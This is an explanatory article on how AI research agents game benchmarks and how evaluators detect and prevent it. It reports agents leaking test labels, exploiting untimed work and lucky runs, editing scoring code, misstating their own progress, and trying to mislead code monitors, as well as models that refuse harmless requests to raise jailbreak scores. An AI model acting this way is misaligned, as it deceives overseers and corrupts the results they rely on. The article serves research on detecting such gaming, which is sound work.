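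The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify this method as the label-correcting one, which had a PGR of 0.78. Anthropic's summary instead describes it as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* accordingly reported that the winning method had failed in production. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested in production.

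The production trial was also narrow. The label-correcting method needs the strong model to have a clear preference between two replies, and its preferences on the production data were too weak. The team measured them only by asking for a one-letter choice, and suspects that a better way of asking would have helped. Later evidence on model size alone is more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that the best methods agents found for ten other alignment problems also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained.

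### A speed record that shrank under audit

The CIFAR-10 speedrun shows more clearly how much each exploit can add. The task was to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, as fast as possible on one processor. In the July 2026 study, three models made five attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access. According to the scoring program, Claude Fable 5 improved on the 1.98-second record by 22.0%.

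Part of that gain was a real advance. Fable 5 began training on pictures shrunk from 32 by 32 pixels to 24 by 24, then moved to 28 by 28 and finally to full size. Early steps on small pictures take much less compute, and this saves more than the slightly longer training adds. The technique is common in speed contests on larger image collections, but it had not appeared in the public CIFAR-10 records. Fable 5 found some form of it in four of its five runs.

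The best run also built the whole stream of altered training pictures before the timer started, although the record solution did that work while the timer was running. It also waited 60 seconds before each timed run, which let the processor cool down and run slightly faster. The cloud service's machines varied in speed, so other runs resubmitted the same program until it landed on a fast one.

The evaluators then measured what each change was worth:

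| Scoring rule | Training time | Improvement over the record |
|---|---|---|
| All work timed, average over many machines | 1.828 s | 7.6% |
| Preparation not timed | 1.766 s | 10.7% |
| Preparation not timed, fast machines only | 1.726 s | 12.7% |

The cooling pause took about another 0.009 seconds off the measured time. Together these exploits would bring the improvement to about 13%, so they don't explain the whole difference between 7.6% and 22.0%. The two figures also come from different timing programs. The agents' program timed the record solution at about 2.16 seconds rather than 1.98, and it measured each version only 4 to 16 times. Another of Fable 5's runs used two processors on a task meant for one and finished at 1.14 seconds. The 22.0% therefore probably reflects more than the exploits in the best run.

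To separate the parts, the evaluators ran each version 200 times. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.015 seconds, the average of four has a standard error of 0.0075 seconds, nearly as large as the effect of the cooling pause. With 200 runs, the standard error falls to about 0.001 seconds, small enough to measure that effect. More runs reduce only random error, however. A program that prepares its data outside the timed period will look fast in all 200 runs, so the evaluators also had to read the code and decide which work should be timed.

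The other two models show that a baseline that is easy to beat can also raise a score, without any cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved on the older starting program by about 23%, mostly by shortening its training schedule. The evaluators had deliberately lengthened that schedule so that the program would pass the accuracy check at the start, so some of the 23% came from reversing their change.

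### Four flaws and the signs that reveal them

The exploits in the two studies come from four flaws in the scoring:

| Flaw | Examples | Sign that gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut in the data | Approving the most common answer, judging code by its author, running the code | The score stays high without the teacher's labels and drops on data that lacks the pattern |
| A score that leaks answers | Learning test labels from changes in the PGR | Successive submissions differ in only a few predictions, and the gain comes from those examples |
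| Unmeasured work | Preparing data before the timer starts, cooling the processor | The whole job takes much longer than the timed part |
| Selection among noisy runs | Choosing lucky seeds or fast machines | Many submissions are nearly identical, and the gain disappears on fresh seeds or other machines |

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks to measure how often agents use them. In one task, agents had to predict a number for each row of a table. Many rows shared a source, such as a device, and the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could therefore look up a source's usual value instead of learning to predict each row's number. This didn't work on the hidden test, where every source was new. Across three tasks and seven agents, LLM judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking.

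The clearest sign of hacking was a drop from the public score to the hidden one. On the task scored by accuracy, the median drop was 25 percentage points in runs that the judges classified as hacking and 0.5 points in the others. The judges could see the hidden scores when they decided, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. About 70% of the honest runs also did slightly worse on the hidden test, so a small drop is very weak evidence of hacking.

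Whether these runs count as cheating is debatable. The table listed each row's source, and the instructions in half of the runs did not warn against using it. A human analyst might well have done the same. The judges' definition of reward hacking also covered ordinary optimisation that ended up using the shortcut. The 57.1% is best read as the share of runs whose gains came from the shortcut, whatever the agent intended.

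An agent can also leave out work that the benchmark doesn't check. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to make a language model produce text faster. The agent returned meaningless filler while the benchmark was running, and the measured speed rose from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. The timer was accurate, but nothing checked the text. Measuring the total running time would not reveal this exploit, so someone would have to look at the output.

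Picking the best of several noisy runs is the hardest exploit to tell from honest work, because rerunning a promising method is good practice. The number and order of the submissions usually show which it is. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, describes teams of four to six Claude agents competing on a leaderboard. One agent decided that the score was mostly noise and sent in more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row. On another task, agents had to improve a blog post scored by an LLM judge. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it in the hope of a luckier score. A reader of that report had seen the same behavior in another project, where Claude knew that only a hidden final test counted, but its last 13 submissions were still one algorithm with different seeds.

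An agent that can edit the scoring program can raise its score without using any of these flaws. In about half of the machine learning runs tested in *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), agents tried to change how the score was calculated or reported. Locking the scoring program stopped these attempts, though it typically made the runs 25–31% slower. Neither of the two main studies reports this kind of tampering, but their agents still found many other flaws to exploit.

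### Why a test on different data can miss a shortcut

Shortcuts usually fail when the data change, but methods that relied on patterns in the data still did well when Wen and colleagues tested them on data from another source. Every task included such a test. For mathematics, they trained on one collection of problems and tested partly on problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition. For coding, part of the test used harder problems than the training data.

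The new problems still had the same patterns. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times, gets it right four times and makes six different mistakes. The correct answer is then the most common one. On a harder problem the model may be right only twice, but the correct answer is still the most common if no mistake occurs twice. Picking the most common answer fails only when the model keeps making the same mistake. The shortcut for coding problems also still works on harder ones if the same models wrote the solutions and the same ones were still more reliable.

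Prasad and colleagues' hidden tests exposed the shortcuts because the researchers had planted them and knew exactly what to remove. A laboratory that doesn't know which shortcut its agents have found can't do this, but it can test the method on a different kind of task, which is likely to break shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Moving a method from chat replies to mathematics is such a test, since a pair of chat replies has no most common answer. The 0.94 is therefore more convincing than a good score on new chat data would have been.

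What counts as a shortcut also depends on the purpose of the experiment. A company that wants to filter out faulty code should run the code, and taking the most common answer is a reasonable way to solve mathematics problems. Both were exploits here because the study was about supervising a model on problems where people can't check the answers and neither method would be available. A program can't easily detect this kind of exploit, because the code does nothing improper. Bowkis and colleagues expect that, at least in the early stages of automation, people will still have to judge whether agents are gaming a measure or improving what it is meant to measure.

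### Finding exploits in the logs

Exploits are hard to detect from a finished paper alone. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, asked a language model to detect flaws in research by two automated systems. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is little better than chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. In one of these flaws, both systems chose which experiments to report partly by their test results, favouring those that did well on the test even when their training or validation results were weak. The paper would show only the experiments selected this way.

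Li and colleagues built HackBench, a collection of 169 research-agent logs that contain exploits, including some from the weak-to-strong task. A typical log has over a million characters and 264 commands, one of which is part of an exploit. They asked eight models to identify the commands that were part of exploits. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of them on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were correct. The weakest found a third.

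These figures may not apply directly to a working laboratory. A model inserted the exploits into 128 of the logs, because natural ones were too rare and too similar. The other 41 logs were flagged as suspicious by a model and then checked by people, so the collection leaves out any natural exploit that the model missed. Every log contains at least one exploit, so the test can't measure how often a reviewer would wrongly flag a run that has none. Still, the results suggest that one pass by an AI reviewer is not enough to rule out an exploit behind a surprising result.

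Researchers can also ask the agent what it is trying to achieve. The Arcadia Impact team puts this question to a copy of the agent's conversation in the middle of a run. A judge model then rates the answer from 0, if the agent is only trying to raise its score, to 100, if it is pursuing the researcher's goal. On a run that the researcher had thought went well, low ratings led the team to three agents, all quite open about what they were doing. One was the agent that was resubmitting near-duplicates, another had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and the third was ignoring the public measure and optimising directly against the held-out one.

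*automated alignment runs are hard to study* warns that an agent could lie in these interviews. One reader added that its answers are weak evidence anyway, because they depend on what the agent expects the questioner to want, and that the hundreds of submissions are a better record. That seems right, but the interviews still help in deciding which part of a long log to read first.

### Whether the agents understood what they were doing

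Some exploits are too elaborate to be accidents. An agent that works out which five answers it is least sure of, and then extracts the labels for those five from the scores, must understand how the scoring works. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives two more reasons to think that agents exploit games deliberately. Agents acknowledge the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, and an agent that has used an exploit once almost always uses it again. The repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that misunderstood the rules would also repeat whatever had worked.

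An agent can recognize a shortcut without questioning whether it is valid. In the study by Prasad and colleagues, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges classified as hacking. But DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its runs and questioned its validity in only 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 35% of its runs and submitted the result anyway.

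Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents 20 small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. The agents had to follow the specification, but the task counted as accepted only if every test passed. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 65–86% of cases. Those three models identified the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. After the researchers added one sentence stating that the specification took priority, there was no cheating in 280 further attempts with seven models.

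So at least some of the cheating came from unclear instructions. An agent told both to follow the specification and to pass every test has to choose when they conflict, though it could also report the conflict. Warnings were much less effective against shortcuts in data. When Prasad and colleagues added a rule against exploiting leaks and duplicates, the rate of reward hacking fell by only 6.2 percentage points. But Li and colleagues found that agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. A likely explanation is that rules work best when violations are easy to recognise. Using a column in a table is harder to recognise as a violation than editing a test, because it looks like ordinary modelling.

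Pressure to keep improving a score can also lead agents to game it. In the CIFAR-10 study, Fable 5 often finished what it considered its legitimate work and wrote a final summary. It turned to cooling pauses and faster machines only after the program running the loop told it to keep improving its score. The Arcadia Impact team saw one agent return to real research after a restart cleared its memory of the competition, then go back to chasing the score when it lost first place. When the researchers asked for good science, the agents kept following the original instruction to maximise the score.

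In the team's most successful run, the score reached its maximum almost immediately. With nothing left to gain on the leaderboard, the agents built harder tests and used them to improve their methods. They did the same when the team repeated the run. Two runs of one task are not much evidence, but they suggest that the agents could do the intended work and that pursuing the score was drawing them away from it.

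An agent's account of its own work does not reliably show which gains are real. In one CIFAR-10 run that made no real progress, Fable 5 took credit for techniques already in the program it was given, and claimed to have started from a time of about 12 seconds when the actual figure was 2.17. It tended to reserve the word "genuine" for real speedups, and described its search for fast machines as a lottery. But it seems to have regarded preparing data outside the timed period as fair, and listed this among its main achievements. That change cut the measured time by 0.062 seconds, more than the fast machines and the cooling pause combined.

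## Building a scored test that search cannot exploit

The evaluators in the weak-to-strong and CIFAR-10 studies found most of the flaws in their scoring only after agents had exploited them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to remove the known flaws from their scoring before the search began. They asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models.

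For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the results so far, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and submitted it for scoring. The agent could train the model on public data or the model's own answers, but not on answers from the agent or any larger model. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the training closed.

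| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
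| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each figure is the best score from a search, usually of 150 or more methods, so luck has raised it somewhat. How much of it is real depends on how well the test was built.

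### Checking each benchmark by hand

Before using a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's responses. They checked that the labels were correct and that the responses showed the bad behaviour itself rather than a misunderstanding of the question. Each benchmark also had to differ from the others that tested for the same failure, and to finish in about 30 minutes. If a benchmark was too slow, they used a representative sample of it or switched to another judge after confirming that both judges gave the same grades.

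This step prevents agents from raising a score by fitting wrong labels or by clearing up a misunderstanding. With three to five scored benchmarks and one held-out benchmark for each of ten failures, people must read roughly 2,000 to 3,000 items, which takes 70 to 100 hours at two minutes each. A sample of 25 examples is enough to catch a bad benchmark but can miss a slightly faulty one. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of that size will contain no wrong labels 28% of the time.

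For each failure, the researchers also chose a model whose scores before training lay between 0.05 and 0.9. A score near 0 may mean the model lacks a skill, and a score near 1 leaves little to improve. Each benchmark needed at least 25 independent examples, and the average was about 200. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 200 examples and 10 points with 25. Several versions of one scenario counted as a single example, because a model that fails one version will probably fail the rest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrases of a question the same way when it estimates error.

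### Combining benchmarks with a geometric mean

To test whether one benchmark was enough, the researchers had a team of agents work on prompt injection and scored them on only one benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection tests, leaving the model worse than before on the second.

The researchers repeated the experiment with three teams of eight agents, each scored on a different jailbreak benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When they tried each team's winning method on three benchmarks it had not been scored on, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents can therefore fit the style of one benchmark even when they can't see its test examples.

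Using several benchmarks raises the question of how to combine them. Suppose a method closes 0.6 of the gap on one benchmark, 0.5 on another and none on a third. The ordinary average is 0.37, which looks respectable even though the method did nothing for a third of the problem. The study used the geometric mean, which multiplies the k shares together and takes the k-th root:

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ)^(1/k)

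Here the result is 0 because one of the shares is 0. The study also gave a score of 0 to any method that made any benchmark worse.

A geometric mean also rewards improving the weakest benchmark. If the shares are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.31. Increasing the lowest share to 0.2 raises the mean to 0.39, while increasing the highest to 0.7 raises it only to 0.33. An ordinary average would reward both changes equally. On sycophancy, the winning method closed 68% of the gap on one test and 33% on another, so its low geometric mean of 26% implies that it closed only about 8% on the third. The ordinary average would have been about 36%.

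However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to noise near zero. If the third benchmark in the first example has not changed but scores 0.01 by luck, the mean jumps from 0 to 0.14. A laboratory could avoid this by counting a benchmark as improved only when the gain is larger than the benchmark's noise.

Using several benchmarks also helps only if they differ enough from each other. For deception, all three scored tests came from one benchmark, MASK, so the 82% covers less variety than it would if the tests came from three different benchmarks.

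### Hiding the test and separating the evaluator

The agents knew which benchmarks counted, the untrained model's score on each, and roughly what would improve it, but they did not see the test examples. The researchers named the benchmarks because human researchers also know which tests they are trying to improve on.

An agent submitted a trained model, and a separate evaluator ran the tests and returned only overall scores. Retraining changes many answers at once, so agents could not easily extract labels by altering a few predictions, the way agents did in the April study by Wen and colleagues. The held-out data belonged to a different user account, and the agents' processes had no permission to read it, so it was protected even if the agents ignored instructions.

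Hiding data for scoring can leave too little for training when labelled examples are scarce. Hambardzumyan and colleagues held back 20% of their labelled examples and did not retrain the final solution on the full set. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave up less training data because they used existing public test sets.

But an agent may remember public tests from its training. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees against overfitting don't cover this, and suggest using data collected after the agent's training ended. The evaluator in the August study could also have revealed less, since it returned a score for every benchmark, whereas Bertran and colleagues used one-bit feedback.

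### Setting limits on side effects

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request. The single-benchmark jailbreak runs therefore rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 28.6%. One rejected model complied with 6% of harmless requests, far below the required 58%.

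In the ten main runs, the evaluator instead limited how much ability the model could lose. After each training run, the evaluator gave the model 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 arithmetic problems and 200 prompts with instructions that a program could check. It rejected the method if the model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

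Methods can pass this rule despite large losses. With 200 prompts and a score near 60%, each interval extends 6.8 points on either side of the score, so two scores must differ by about 13.6 points before their intervals stop overlapping. Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the actual threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points, depending on the test. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them, and all of those methods passed. Arithmetic scores fell by 10.0 points in the reward-hacking run and by 5.0 in the social-bias run. General knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight runs.

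Any one of these drops might be noise, but ten out of ten are hard to explain that way. If the runs were independent, the probability of all ten dropping by chance would be 1 in 1,024. Some runs shared a model and therefore a baseline measurement, but even counting only one independent result for each of the five models gives 1 in 32. The size of the drops makes chance even less likely. The training almost certainly made the models worse at following instructions.

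The paper now describes its results more cautiously. The abstract of the first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claimed to preserve general capability. The current version says "largely preserving" and has a narrower title. Anthropic's summary still says the agents found their fixes "without degrading capabilities", which the instruction-following results contradict.

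#### A stricter check

A better statistical test would have detected some of these losses with the same 200 prompts. Even an ordinary test of the difference between two independent scores can detect a drop of about 10 points. A paired test does better because it compares the two models' answers to each prompt. Suppose the trained model fails 30 prompts that the untrained model passed, and passes 10 that the untrained model failed. The score falls by 10 points, which the study's rule allows. But if training had made no difference, the 40 changed results would split this unevenly only about 0.2% of the time.

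Even a paired test will miss small losses if the sample is too small, so failing to find a drop doesn't prove there was none. In a non-inferiority test, a method passes only if the data rule out a drop larger than a margin set in advance. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points to compare compressed coding models with more precise versions. Even with 542 tasks, two of its three adjusted results narrowly missed the usual 5% significance level.

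*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends calculating how many prompts a benchmark needs before building it. For example, if training changes the result on a fifth of the prompts but causes no overall loss, the benchmark needs about 1,400 prompts to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point drop. That is seven times as many as the study used. Running that many for every submission would slow the search, so a laboratory could keep the rough check during the search and apply the strict one only to finalists.

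### Recording the method and reviewing the code

Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper without results. It explained why the method should work, gave the training objective, data and settings, and cited at least five earlier works. The system then froze the text and later published it next to the score, so the agent could not change its explanation to fit the result.

One Opus 4.8 monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or answers from a larger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two didn't match or if the paper left out something needed to reproduce it. The evaluator scored only the exact code that the monitors had approved.

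These papers did not define success in advance, so they could not prevent the bias that comes from choosing the best of 150 methods. They did record how many methods the agents had tried, 1,601 in all, and what was in the ones that failed. For example, for seven of the ten failures, the better methods had not used noticeably more training data. Reading every paper would take about 270 hours at ten minutes each, so people would mainly read those on the winning methods.

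After the runs, the researchers had another model score each part of every agent's log for signs of cheating, and Opus 4.8 then read the suspicious logs in full. This confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%:

- In 26, the agent reran the same model in the hope of a luckier score.
- In 10, it made training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor.
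- In 8, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. One agent intended to "defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

Some attempts belong to more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three for its failure. The researchers did not select any of the 39 as a final result. Reruns are hard for a code reviewer to stop because the code is legitimate. Retesting the finalists on fresh seeds would deal with them better.

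The true rate of cheating may be higher than 2.4%, because the agents, the code reviewers and the final log reviewer were all Opus 4.8 and may share blind spots. Even the best log reviewer that Li and colleagues tested missed some exploits.

### Keeping a final test for the end

For each failure, the researchers held out one benchmark that the agents never saw or heard about. It had to test the same underlying problem with different material. For example, lying under pressure is a different problem from following an instruction to lie, so a fix for one might do nothing for the other. Some held-out tests were much more demanding than others. The one for power seeking used new games from the same benchmark, while the one for prompt injection moved from text to an agent using tools.

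On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods for each failure, so they needed another test for the final check.

They used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. An auditor model invents a situation meant to bring out the bad behaviour and talks to the model under test. A judge then rates the worst thing the tested model does from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both the auditor and the judge. The selected methods made the models safer for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained.

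#### What the audit adds to the search score

For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard:

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained with a method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained with a method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained with the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

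For deception, the method near the bottom had a geometric mean just above zero but left the model worse than no training did. Moving from the middle method to the top one added almost no safety. For prompt injection, the middle method achieved 6.2 points of the 6.6-point improvement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that the benchmarks may have had no more useful signal to offer, that such small models may have reached their limit, or that the gains were continuing too slowly to detect. Four methods per failure are too few to tell. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a laboratory could save money by auditing a few mid-ranked methods early and ending the search when the audit scores stop improving.

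Another experiment shows more directly why a final test matters. In two extra runs, the agents could train only with methods that an LLM judge considered surprising. On sycophancy, the resulting method beat the winner from the ordinary runs on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, so choosing by benchmark score would have meant picking the wrong method. On power seeking, the two methods had about the same benchmark score, but the surprising one was far safer in the audit.

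### Correcting ten failures at once

Training that fixes one failure can worsen another, and measuring only one failure will not reveal this. The researchers therefore ran two larger searches that scored ten kinds of harm together, using open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In each search, twelve agents worked for a week with eight processors each, about 16,000 processor-hours in total. Running 30 to 50 benchmarks on every submission would have taken too long, so the researchers used Petri for scoring, which meant it could no longer serve as the independent final test.

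The ordinary geometric mean also had to change. The untrained models were already fairly safe in most of the ten areas, so a method could easily leave one unchanged and score zero. The new score was:

(number of areas improved / 10) × (geometric mean of the shares in those areas)

If eight areas each improve by 0.25 and two stay the same, the score is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, the same as if all ten had improved by 0.20. The formula treats an area that gets worse like one that stays the same, so a separate rule rejected any model that got significantly worse in any area. Other rules rejected models that produced gibberish (which a judge would rate harmless), refused more harmless requests than before, or recognised more often that they were being tested.

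The limit on refusals mattered most. In the run with the smaller model, it was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections. The best accepted method scored 21.6%, while the best rejected one scored 48.0%. Enforcing the limit therefore gave up more than half of the apparent safety gain, but to keep that gain, the laboratory would have had to accept a less helpful model.

Both winners only just met the limit. The rule compared the lower end of each model's confidence interval with a fixed limit. The smaller model's winner matched the limit at 1.024 on a ten-point scale, and the larger model's winner passed by 0.001. This is expected when refusing more improves the result of the search, since the best allowed score will usually lie at the limit. It also creates a selection bias, because a method slightly over the limit can win through a lucky measurement. Measuring the winner's refusals again on new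 conversations would correct for this.

### Training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The researchers also applied the joint method to a version of Claude Opus 4.8 saved partway through training. This version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. The agent was Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly lower on an index of general capability (156 compared with 158). The agent could create training data but not change the training method.

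In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%, so the agent achieved about nine-tenths of that model's improvement on these ten failures.

However, the 65% comes from the same type of audit that guided the search, with no separate final test, so part of it may be luck or adaptation to the audit. The comparison also covers only the ten failures the agent was working on, whereas production training has to prevent many others. Anthropic's estimate that the winning data was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure is therefore weak evidence of what it would take to align a model for release. The result is still impressive because it shows that a model can efficiently correct measurable faults in a slightly more capable one.

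### Agents compared with 28 researchers

To set a human baseline, the team recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a published paper on at least one of the failures. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and proposed 30 methods for seven failures. The team implemented each method and trained it with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

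The agents had a large advantage because they could test a method, see its score and try again about 150 times. The researchers could not test anything. An agent whose method failed the capability check could also fix it and resubmit, while a human idea that failed scored zero. Human ideas passed the check with a score above zero on only four of the seven failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept that this is not a direct comparison, and that choosing the best of so many scores biases the agents' result upwards.

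In its summary, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is the average of six people's single ideas. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Depending on whether that means percent or percentage points, the best human idea closed between 62% and 71% of the gap without any testing.

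That idea was also very similar to the agents' winning method, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. Much of the agents' lead on deception may therefore have come from testing and adjustment, which are cheap for agents. At the study's estimate of $4 an hour per agent, five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, not counting the processors, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

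Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that did not. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that people were still pivotal when agents worked on creating benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. The two results are compatible if people now contribute most by deciding what to measure. In the August study, people chose the failures and benchmarks before the agents started.

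### Failures that the tests cannot detect

Agents can work only on failures that somebody has measured. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one. Others may be too rare to appear in a few hundred test conversations. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model would normally go through before release. The three capability tests would not detect damage to other skills, such as writing code.

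The search relied on quick feedback, which won't always be available. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing one correction could take weeks instead of half an hour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

The researchers are also unsure how well the safeguards would hold up against an agent determined to cheat. Their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and one that was might tamper with the scoring or overfit the held-out data. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of later models.

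For failures without a benchmark, the researchers propose a tool that turns a few examples of a new problem into a realistic test. They also suggest training a model on the history of earlier AI systems to predict which failures the next system will have. Both would need the same hand-checking as the original benchmarks, and a forecast based on past failures might well miss a new kind of failure.

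## Writing rubrics that training cannot game

Chen, Wen and Kirchner could score ten failures automatically because existing benchmarks counted them. No benchmark counts whether a medical explanation is clear, or whether an answer to a science question covers what matters. Developers often have an LLM judge grade such answers against a rubric, then train a model on the grades. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production models whose developers report using rubric-like criteria.

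### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a reference answer to each prompt and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 self-contained criteria, each labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The model being trained then writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16, and an LLM judge gives each answer a yes or no on every criterion. The training program combines those verdicts into one score per answer and makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

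Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

reward = (weights of the good points present + weights of the faults absent) / (sum of all weights)

Penalties count as positive weights here, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. A short answer warns about bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist for a safer painkiller. A padded answer adds a list of warning signs, but also falsely claims that taking the two drugs a few hours apart removes the risk.

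| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause bleeding | 5 | yes | yes |
| Suggests asking about a safer painkiller | 3 | yes | yes |
| Lists the warning signs of bleeding | 2 | no | yes |
| Contains a factual error | −4 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 12/14 = 0.86 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| Reward if the penalty is left out | | 8/10 = 0.80 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

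Training favours the dangerous, padded answer over the short one unless the penalty for the error is larger than 2, the weight of the point that the short answer missed. The judge also has to detect the error. If it does so less than half the time, the padded answer scores higher on average even with a penalty of 4.

### Telling a bad judge from a bad rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tried to measure these two problems separately. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but they did not use its grades in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority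 on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the stronger judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

The researchers looked for judging errors by comparing the training judge's verdicts with the panel's on the same answers and the same rubric. They looked for omissions in the rubric by comparing the panel's verdicts when it had the rubric with its verdicts when it had none. If the panel prefers the trained model only when using the rubric, the rubric probably omits something that matters.

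They measured judging errors with an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate was the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged most of what the model was newly rewarded for to be wrong. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak judge, so the problem was not limited to the smallest model.

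Part of the rise may come from noise in the judge's verdicts. As a model runs out of real improvements, random changes in those verdicts make up more of the new credits, even if the model learns no new ways to exploit the judge. But an outside test, a set of medical conversations called HealthBench with rubrics written by physicians, suggests that answers also got worse. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 by the end. The researchers trained each version only once, so they can't say how much these scores would vary between seeds.

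The rates under the strong judge may overstate its errors. When checked against medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel's members, so some of the rejected credits may be disagreements between equally good judges.

### Three recurring judging errors

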